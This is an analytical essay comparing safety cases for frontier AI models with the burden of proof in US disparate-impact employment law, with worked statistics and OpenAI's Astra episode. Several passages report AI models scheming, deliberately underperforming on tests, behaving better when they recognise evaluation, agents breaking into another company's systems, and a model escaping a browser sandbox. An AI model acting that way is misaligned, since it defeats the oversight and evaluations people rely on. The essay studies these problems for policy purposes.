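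Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model, and it matters because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving a developer perhaps a hundred models, some of which follow instructions only when they seem to be observed. All the models behave identically on the test questions, so the developer has to identify the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no findings from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what individual parts of a model do, that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

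Developmental evidence comes from how the developer designed and trained the model. The strongest version would be a mathematical proof that a training method produces models with a certain safety property, though this was still largely an aspiration for frontier models in 2024. Operational evidence concerns the company, including its information security, safety culture and emergency plans. Security belongs in a safety case because a thief who copies a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

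Evidence often shows that a risk has fallen without showing that it is low enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A training method reduced the rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but the developer would still have to show how the rate in tests relates to the probability of catastrophe. If it cannot, the evidence is inconclusive and the developer has not met its burden.

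### An example: arguing that a model cannot help amateur hackers

A developer using the template by Goemans and colleagues tries to show that its model would not let a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who is one level more skilled. Testing this on a real power grid would be dangerous, so the developer uses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. The proxy tasks here are capture-the-flag exercises, a standard kind of hacking puzzle.

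In a hypothetical set of 100 exercises, apprentices solve 40, while non-experts solve 5 by themselves and 12 with the model's help. These scores are only one part of the case. The table combines the template with the general structure that Clymer and colleagues give for inability arguments.

| Premise | Evidence that supports it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Earlier research and advice from security experts | An easier attack that nobody considered |
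| People who cannot solve the exercises could not carry out the attacks | Expert judgement and trials with people of known skill | A real attack that needs different skills |
| Non-experts using the model do not match apprentices | The scores of 12 and 40 | Too few participants or too little time |
| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Results after extra training on worked solutions | A model that deliberately underperforms |
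| The model will stay below the apprentice level while it is deployed | Failure on easier exercises, forecasts and continued monitoring | Better software that users build around the model |
| The testers are about as resourceful as real attackers | A comparison of their skills, money and motivation | A better-funded group of attackers |

Most of the work is showing that the score of 12 reflects the model's actual ability. A model that helps non-experts solve the exercises plainly has some of the ability, but failure might mean either that the model lacks it or only that the testers did not find the right instructions. Extra training helps distinguish these explanations, but Clymer and colleagues warn that researchers do not fully understand when it works. A reviewer who remains unsure should reject the case.

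Small doubts about the premises also add up. If a reviewer thinks each of the six premises is 95% likely to be true and treats them as independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If any premise is false, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, although it may still be.

The argument a developer can make also depends on the scores. If non-experts using the model solved 38 exercises, they would still be behind the apprentices, but the margin would be too small to allow for a year of improvements in how people use the model. If they solved 50, the developer would have to drop the inability argument and show that its safeguards prevent misuse.

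The template handles new kinds of attack differently, because a developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined. It relies on evidence that the developer will monitor the model, revise the safety case when a new risk appears and respond effectively. The developer therefore looks for these attacks after releasing the model, which is closer to the timing in employment law. Feakins and colleagues object that the template puts this evidence directly under the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks, without an argument connecting the two. Their objection is reasonable, because good monitoring may reveal a new attack without showing beforehand that the model could not assist with one.

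### Review and permission

The reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the smaller claims and whether those claims support the main one. Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers also repeat some of the developer's tests. The burden of persuasion stays with the developer, so the reviewer can reject a case simply because an important premise lacks support.

A reviewer may still miss what the developer has left out. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" explaining how the system could cause a catastrophe, and that the regulator consider it alongside the safety case. They compare this to putting the AI system on trial. The idea comes from the Nimrod review, which proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases.

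Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. That decision does not show that safety cases and risk cases would work badly together, and a second team with a reason to look for faults seems useful when the first has a product to sell. But the outside experts should only have to raise a doubt that the developer cannot answer. If regulators came to expect a complete risk case before refusing permission, those experts would carry much the same burden as the challenger in a disparate-impact case.

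The regulator then grants or refuses permission. If it is undecided, it should refuse, and the developer can return with more evidence, stronger safeguards or a narrower claim. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody may yet know how to write an adequate case for some very capable future systems, and think developers should not deploy such systems until someone does.

Once regulators approve a model, the default changes, and the model stays available unless someone finds a problem. Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to keep checking the system, and regulators to withdraw approval immediately if new evidence invalidates the safety case. The developer bears the full burden of proof again when the approved period ends and it asks for an extension. A shorter period therefore makes the rule stricter, even if the limits on risk stay the same.

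### What safety engineers would change

Researchers who work on safety cases in other industries have criticised the AI proposals for borrowing too little from those industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that the AI versions concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. They point out that an aeroplane is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only one of the checks. They think an AI developer should start its safety case before training and maintain it until it retires the model. The case would then cover decisions such as whether to remove material about biological weapons from the training data.

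This is partly a dispute about emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues also recommend starting the case during development and updating it after deployment. But it affects when the burden begins. If the developer only has to justify deployment, it may train whatever model it likes and test it afterwards, when it has already spent the money and has a strong reason to find the results reassuring. Starting the safety case earlier would make the developer explain its choices while it can still change them cheaply.

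Feakins and colleagues also want developers to record the risk that remains after their safeguards are applied and to name someone responsible for accepting it. British safety regulation often requires companies to reduce such risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under that standard, meeting a fixed limit might not be enough if the developer could cheaply make the model safer.

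Habli and colleagues raise the different problem that a model does little harm by itself. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous only if someone with hostile intentions and the necessary materials can use it. Their BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument therefore places the safety case for a model inside a larger case for the system that uses it and the setting in which people use that system. If a hospital bought a diagnostic tool built on a frontier model, the case would have to cover the model, the tool and the doctors who rely on it. The developer could not supply all that evidence, so the hospital or the toolmaker would presumably share the burden.

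The BIG argument also includes a justice claim that the system's benefits, its remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Supporting this claim requires showing that no group bears the risks without receiving any benefit, and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into specific requirements. If an employer had to make this kind of case for an AI hiring tool, it would have to address unequal effects before using the tool to reject anyone.

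## What starts the duty to justify

An employer does not have to justify a practice until a challenger proves that it causes a disparity. The challenger usually begins by comparing selection rates, and there are two common ways to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

### Measuring a disparity

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse company, which selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The four-fifths rule divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, and 42% divided by 60% is 0.70. Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of disparate impact.

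Statistical significance concerns whether chance could easily explain the gap. The company selected 102 of the 200 applicants, or 51%. Even if men and women had the same 51% chance, their selection rates would differ a little from one group of applicants to the next. The standard deviation of that difference, which measures how much it typically varies, is

√(0.51 × 0.49 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

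The actual difference is 0.18. Dividing it by 0.071 gives a z-score of about 2.5, so the gap is about two and a half standard deviations from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ninety. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty, which corresponds to a z-score of about 2. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries, the Supreme Court remarked that a social scientist would doubt that chance explained a gap of more than two or three standard deviations. Courts have since used this as a rough guide in employment cases.

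The two measures can disagree, because the number of applicants affects the z-score but not the ratio:

| Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 2.5 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.3 |

The company with 20 applicants fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap would disappear if it had picked one more woman and one fewer man. The company with 20,000 applicants passes easily, even though its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

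The four-fifths rule is a screening rule for deciding which employers to look at more closely. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, explain that regulators with limited resources use it outside court. In court, a challenger does not have to show a ratio below 0.80, and showing one does not guarantee a prima facie case. Judges give more weight to significance tests. Title VII does not contain the ratio, and the Guidelines allow exceptions for small numbers and for smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant.

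The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 98% of men and 95% of women pass a test, the women's pass rate is 0.97 of the men's, but women fail two and a half times as often. Watkins and colleagues complain that popular software for checking AI systems for bias labels the ratio "disparate impact", as though the calculation settled the legal question. A company whose hiring model has a ratio of 0.81 could still lose in court.

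Significance tests do not settle the question either, because someone still has to choose the comparison population. A court deciding whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women might compare its firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Watkins and colleagues note that some challenges have failed because the comparison population was too broad.

The EEOC's planned withdrawal of the Guidelines would probably remove the four-fifths rule without changing what a challenger has to prove in court.

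### Tracing the gap to a practice

A large and significant gap is still not enough, because the employer's practice may not have caused it. Suppose the warehouse company has two depots, both of which use the same written test:

| Depot | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| North | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| South | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Total | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

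The totals are unchanged, so the ratio is still 0.70 and the z-score about 2.5. But each depot selected men and women at the same rate. The overall gap exists because most of the women applied to the depot with the lower selection rate. A woman who blamed the written test would lose, though she might have a case if the company's recruiters had steered women towards the southern depot.

After *Wards Cove*, Congress kept the requirement that challengers identify a specific practice. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that this requirement protects employers from liability for the "myriad of innocent causes" of an unbalanced workforce. This focus on particular practices can also help challengers. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion in a state agency. Connecticut then promoted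 a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates and argued that its overall results were fair. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the test had still denied the people who failed it a chance to compete.

### Compute, capability and the plan to deploy

An unreleased AI model has no selection rates or other record of effects on the public. A rule for frontier models therefore needs a trigger that developers or regulators can observe before release.

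One possible trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if this number exceeds 10²⁵. Developers can estimate it in advance as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, but would probably be no more dangerous.

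*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes compute as the common first measure for identifying models that need closer examination. Compute resembles the four-fifths rule in this respect, but it measures what went into a model rather than results.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Before release, a model that reaches High must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical must also have such safeguards during development. The duty to test starts earlier, because the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. Preset scores on automated tests indicate when a model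 may have reached a threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or needs more thorough testing.

The same developer can face both kinds of trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, follows compute thresholds set in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

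OpenAI has also proposed a measure that outsiders could in principle compare across companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for shared safety standards. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability level. The main measure would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 roughly means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better.

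Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on reporting by TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. The scores also do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

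The remaining option is to trigger the duty when a developer plans to deploy a frontier model, as Wasil and colleagues' proposal for affirmative safety broadly does. A developer then couldn't avoid the duty by testing badly, but the law would still need to define "frontier model", probably by compute or capability.

These triggers treat uncertainty about a model's abilities differently:

| Trigger | When the developer can know that it applies | If nobody knows whether the model is dangerous |
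|---|---|---|
| Compute above a set amount | Before training | The duty depends only on compute |
| Capability threshold reached | After testing | The duty does not start |
| Capability threshold not ruled out | After testing | The duty starts |
| Plan to deploy a frontier model | When it makes the plan | The duty starts |

Suppose reviewers think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the duty to justify starts only when the ability is more likely than not, the developer has nothing to justify. If the duty applies unless the developer has ruled the ability out, the developer must justify the model or find better evidence that it lacks the ability. The second rule is close to full affirmative safety, because the developer can avoid the duty only by proving that the model lacks the ability, which is also the first argument it would try in a safety case.

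### When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level

OpenAI applied the stricter approach to Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on early test results and expert assessments. A model reaches that level if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

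Although OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, it tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and began monitoring all uses in which the model takes actions as well as answering questions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule for individual alerts that also calls for a pause when there is doubt. If monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

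OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a broader slowdown, in which the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did so partly because of doubt about Astra and partly because other OpenAI agents had recently broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

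On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the additional evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it.

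The finding did not prevent release. On the same day, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, although it would initially limit access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI later gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers. The Critical level thus worked much like a prima facie case, requiring OpenAI to justify release.

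But OpenAI imposed this demand on itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before the designation, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. This may be consistent with the framework, since OpenAI considered its new requirements adequate. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged its own response. The episode shows that a developer can act on doubt, but it is weak evidence that developers will do so when they have more to lose.

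### A capability evaluation as a prima facie case

A legislature could make this kind of finding legally binding. If a regulator showed that a model had reached a capability threshold, or that the developer could not rule it out, the developer would have to justify deployment. Parts of the procedure would resemble employment law. OpenAI's automated tests are a quick first screen, like the four-fifths rule, and closer study follows if the result is worrying.

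The Preparedness Framework has a counterpart to the requirement that a specific practice cause the disparity. A model reaches the framework's High level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This comparison is meant to separate the danger the model adds from the danger that already existed.

The analogy is weaker for harm. A disparity in selection rates is itself the outcome that Title VII treats as suspect, because the women the practice excluded have already lost a chance of work. The open question is whether the employer had a good enough reason. A capability, however, is only a possible cause of harm. Astra's hacking ability would hurt a hospital only if somebody misused the model or it acted without authorisation, and the safeguards and the hospital's own defences then failed.

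The ability can also prevent harm. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated highly severe and has begun to fix. Excluded applicants get no comparable benefit from a disparity.

Negative results are also less informative for AI models. If an employer's complete records show that men and women passed a test at the same rate, no disparity existed among those applicants. But a model may fail a hacking test that it could have passed, for example because it recognised the test. The Preparedness Framework therefore treats any single set of results as a lower limit on what the model can do. If a regulator could demand a justification only after a positive result, it would miss models whose abilities the tests had failed to reveal.

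A capability trigger can also miss harms that do not depend on exceptional ability. Raman and colleagues criticise the industry's focus on such abilities because it leaves out harms such as large-scale discrimination. A hiring model of ordinary ability could reject women at thousands of companies without approaching any of OpenAI's thresholds.

A capability evaluation can therefore serve the same procedural purpose as a prima facie case by identifying which models a developer must justify. It cannot serve as evidence that the developer has already wronged somebody, so the argument for requiring a justification has to rest on how severe the harm could be and how hard it would be to repair.

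### Why a lawsuit usually has to wait

Private lawsuits are a poor way to start this duty because federal courts require standing. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused. The rejected warehouse applicant can point to the job she did not get, but someone who fears what a new AI model might do usually has no comparable injury.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed the US government to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected the government to intercept their conversations with foreign clients and sources. The Supreme Court held that, to have standing to sue, they had to show that this injury was "certainly impending", and it listed five things that would have to happen before the injury occurred. Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel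 abroad and talk in person, but the Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative harm.

*TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) dealt more directly with damages. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had put misleading alerts in the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports about 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that those people could seek damages for the alerts, but that the other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed inside the company. A risk of future harm is not enough by itself for damages, but it can support a request for a court order to prevent the harm if the risk is sufficiently imminent and substantial.

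Neither case involved frontier AI, but a hospital that feared an attack using Astra would probably face the same obstacle. It could not get damages before an attack, and buying better security would not give it standing. A preventive order would also be hard to get. A 1 in 1,000 risk that a model enables biological weapons would be 100 times Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit, but a judge would be unlikely to call the harm imminent.

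Under these restrictions, a government agency can still enforce a safety law, since it does not need to show a personal injury. Congress can also require developers to apply for approval before deployment, which does not depend on anyone suing. A duty that starts before any injury therefore depends mainly on regulators, whereas individual job applicants can enforce Title VII themselves.

### What an employer may do about a predicted lawsuit

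An employer can discover a disparity before anyone challenges it, but *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits how the employer may respond. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters written exams for promotion. The pass rate on the captain's exam was 64% for white candidates and 37.5% for both Black and Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had passed, nearly all of them white, sued for intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

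The Court accepted that the pass rates were enough for a prima facie case against New Haven. But as the Office of Legal Counsel explains, an employer that wants to throw out test results because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for using them. The city therefore needed strong evidence either that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity, and it had too little evidence of either. A disparity can thus oblige an employer to defend a test in court without allowing it to discard the results because of race.

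The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. After the test, candidates who passed have expectations that the employer may not so easily set aside on racial grounds. This is a reason for employers to examine hiring tests early, even though Title VII does not require them to.

An AI developer has far more freedom to act on a prediction. OpenAI could delay work on Astra over an unresolved doubt, since customers had no right to receive the model by a certain date. Precautions still have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might wrongly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). But these drawbacks are easier to justify than denying a promotion because of race, so a lower standard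 of evidence makes more sense for a developer's precautions than for New Haven's decision.

### When nearly everything meets the trigger

The law professor Gail Heriot's main objection, in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), is that nearly every job requirement favours some group defined by race, sex, religion or national origin. Almost any practice could therefore fail the first step, so that step does little to separate suspicious practices from ordinary ones and gives enforcement agencies great freedom to choose whom to pursue. The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument relies on the same premise.

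This objection has some statistical basis. If an employer makes ten independent comparisons between groups and none of the underlying differences is real, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For very large employers, a gap of only three percentage points can also be highly significant, as in the example with 20,000 applicants.

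One reply is that a statistically significant difference alone does not start the duty to justify, because the challenger must also trace the difference to a specific practice. Courts can also require the difference to be large enough to have practical importance. Another reply is that the employer only has to justify the practice, and a useful test should survive that scrutiny. This reply is less convincing for a small company that cannot afford to study its test, and may settle a weak claim or abandon a good test.

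Heriot's objection is a good reason to ignore trivial gaps, but not to let employers keep large ones without explanation. The four-fifths rule helps agencies ignore trivial gaps, so employers who share Heriot's concern may have reason to regret its withdrawal.

Capability triggers face a similar objection. A model that can teach chemistry or repair software can also provide information that a criminal could use, and testing can rarely rule out every dangerous ability. If any doubt about a dangerous ability triggered the duty, almost every frontier model would be subject to it.

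Developers can reduce this problem by defining the threshold narrowly. The Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be one that existing tools could not cause in the same way, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. For several years these thresholds distinguished between models, and OpenAI rated even GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, only High for cybersecurity.

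Capability levels will distinguish less well between models as models improve. GPT-6 Cyber reached the Critical level about two months after Astra, and if the definition stays the same, most new frontier models may eventually reach it. The duty to justify would then apply to most planned deployments of new frontier models. That would be a weaker objection than Heriot's, because only a few companies develop frontier models, while Title VII applies to employers throughout the economy.

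## What the employer or developer has to prove

Once the duty to justify arises, an employer and an AI developer have to give quite different answers. By the second step of a disparate-impact case, the applicant has already proved that the warehouse company's written test screens out more of one group, so the company argues that the test is useful enough to keep anyway. Lawyers call this "confession and avoidance", because the defendant accepts the damaging fact and offers a reason why it should not be liable. A developer's safety case is closer to a denial, because the developer claims that its system is very unlikely to cause the harm.

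The employer and the developer need different kinds of evidence. The employer has to show that a link exists between test scores and good work, and it can look for that link in the records of people it has already hired. The developer has to show that its model will almost never cause serious harm.

The contrast is weaker when a developer relies on safeguards, because the developer then concedes that its model has a dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues also expect some risk to remain in most systems. But the developer still argues that the remaining risk is small, whereas an employer argues that it has a good enough reason for a disparity that may be large.

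### Where the benefits come in

The employer can defend the test only by showing that it benefits the employer's own business in the position at issue. The warehouse company can point to faster packing or fewer accidents, but not to the good its hiring policies do for the local economy.

Title VII does not specify whether a larger disparity requires a larger benefit. The Uniform Guidelines suggest so, because they call for close review of a test that has a large disparate impact and only a weak link to job performance. Gail Heriot, whom the Office of Legal Counsel quotes, reads them as requiring a link "strong enough to justify" the disparity. The Office rejects this kind of weighing because, under its rational-purpose reading, a practice only has to be helpful.

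With safety cases, the regulator considers benefits only when setting the acceptable-risk threshold, so a model that might speed up cancer research faces the same threshold as one that writes advertisements.

A developer can also cite the burden of a precaution under the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which would let it refuse one that would severely weaken its model for a tiny gain in safety. Feakins and colleagues think the rule also helps with the problem that, if extinction counts as an infinite harm, even a negligible chance of it seems to forbid deployment. But the rule cannot solve this problem by itself, because no finite burden is out of proportion to an infinite harm. Somebody still has to decide what probability of extinction is low enough to accept.

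### How an employer validates a test

The Uniform Guidelines recognise three ways of validating a test, which the Office of Legal Counsel summarises before objecting to them.

Criterion-related validity means that data show a link between test scores and important parts of the work. The "criterion" is the employer's measure of performance, such as orders packed per hour.

Content validity means that the test is a representative sample of the job. For example, the warehouse company could ask applicants to scan and sort real parcels. The Guidelines do not let an employer rely mainly on this method for a test of a general mental trait, so it would not have justified the intelligence test in *Griggs*.

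A test has construct validity if it measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well. The federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* describe proving this as "an extensive and arduous effort", partly because the employer also needs criterion-related studies.

The main result of a criterion-related study is usually a correlation. Here the warehouse company compares the test scores of five packers with their output. A real study would need far more people, but five are enough to show the calculation.

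| Packer | Test score | Orders per hour | Score minus average | Orders minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 28 | −20 | −2 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 33 | −10 | 3 | −30 |
| C | 60 | 28 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 20 |

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. The products in the last column add up to 30. The squared differences from the average add up to 1,000 for the scores and 18 for the orders, so

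*r* = 30 / √(1,000 × 18) ≈ 0.22

Squaring *r* gives 0.05, so the scores account for about 5% of the variation in output. If scores and output both follow a bell curve, about 57 in 100 people with above-average scores will also be above average at packing, compared with 50 in 100 if the test were useless. But about 43 in 100 people with below-average scores will also be above average at packing, and their scores would count against them.

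With five packers, chance could easily produce this correlation. Under the Guidelines, a correlation generally has to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A correlation of 0.22 reaches that level with about 80 workers. The company would need about 160 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size.

The figure of 0.22 is realistic. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports this correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance in data from this century. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimate was 0.51, and a 2022 reanalysis put the figure for twentieth-century data at 0.31.

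The earlier estimate was too high largely because of a statistical adjustment. An employer usually knows how well people perform on the job only if it hired them, and those people tend to have higher scores than the people it rejected. This narrower range of scores can make the correlation look weaker than it is, so researchers adjust the figure upwards. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses flaws, unnoticed until 2022, in how earlier studies made this adjustment.

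Proper validation is expensive. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It cites Heriot's complaint that a typical employer would find them incomprehensible. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) also says that the requirements have made testing programmes costly and difficult to defend.

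The count somewhat overstates the burden. Some of the items, such as the average and spread of the scores, would appear in any competent study. Sample size is the more serious problem, because a company with forty packers is unlikely to get a significant result however carefully it keeps its records. The Guidelines partly address this with provisions on cooperative studies and on using other people's studies.

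Employers would have little left to prove if they could assume that a common test is valid. The Guidelines, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, include a section headed "No assumption of validity", but the Office of Legal Counsel would presume that aptitude tests are job-related.

### How hard it is to exclude a rare harm

An employer may be able to make its case with evidence from 160 workers, but a developer that tried to prove a very low failure rate by testing alone would need far more.

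Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and never gets a dangerous result. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

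| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Establishing a bound of 1 in 100,000, the strictest illustrative limit in *Affirmative safety*, therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If the model failed once, the tester would need about 474,000 trials in total to establish the same bound.

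Computers can run 300,000 automated tests, but nobody could run that many trials in which people attempt a difficult task with a model's help. Even the automated tests would only bound the failure rate per trial under test conditions. The developer has to prove something about the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on how often people use the model and what happens after a failure.

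If customers use the model a billion times a year, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 allows 10,000 failures a year. Most would be harmless, but if one failure in a million led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1%, or a thousand times the limit. The 300,000 trials provide no information about how often a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

The trials may not be independent either. If a tester produces 300,000 prompts by rewording 300 basic questions, the results may be little more informative than those of 300 independent trials, for which the bound is 1%. Attackers also keep looking for wording that works, rather than choosing questions at random, and they can share what they find.

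Other industries do not rely on this kind of test for their rarest accidents. The US limit on core damage in a reactor is once in 10,000 years, and proving from operating experience alone that a design meets it would take about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Designers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and calculate how those failures could combine. They can do this because they understand the parts and can test them separately.

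*Affirmative safety* uses the physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to illustrate why understanding matters. Seals had eroded unexpectedly on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely. Feynman warned that this was no guarantee for the next flight unless somebody completely understood the problem. A long run of clean tests on a poorly understood model has the same weakness.

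Developers could strengthen their case by showing that they understand the model. *Affirmative safety* suggests asking them to predict how it will behave in new situations. Mathematical proof of safety is further off. The most common proofs about AI models show that small changes to an input will not change the output, which is much less than showing that a model cannot help somebody build a weapon. Feakins and colleagues doubt that such formal methods can handle the complexity of general-purpose models.

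### Whether the tests measure the right thing

An employer can run a criterion-related study, which compares scores on its hiring test with later job performance. A developer can't do this for a safety test, because it would have to compare many models' test results with the catastrophes they caused. The developer's remaining options fit two other employment terms fairly well, though neither term is standard in AI safety. It can make the test resemble the dangerous task, which is something like content validity, or try to measure a trait such as honesty, which is something like construct validity.

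These methods work only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen test example as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Much stronger models have since appeared, so the gap with people may have closed.

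Models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, reports that training cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. However, the models often mentioned in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness made covert behaviour less common. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, in which case it would shrink in ordinary use.

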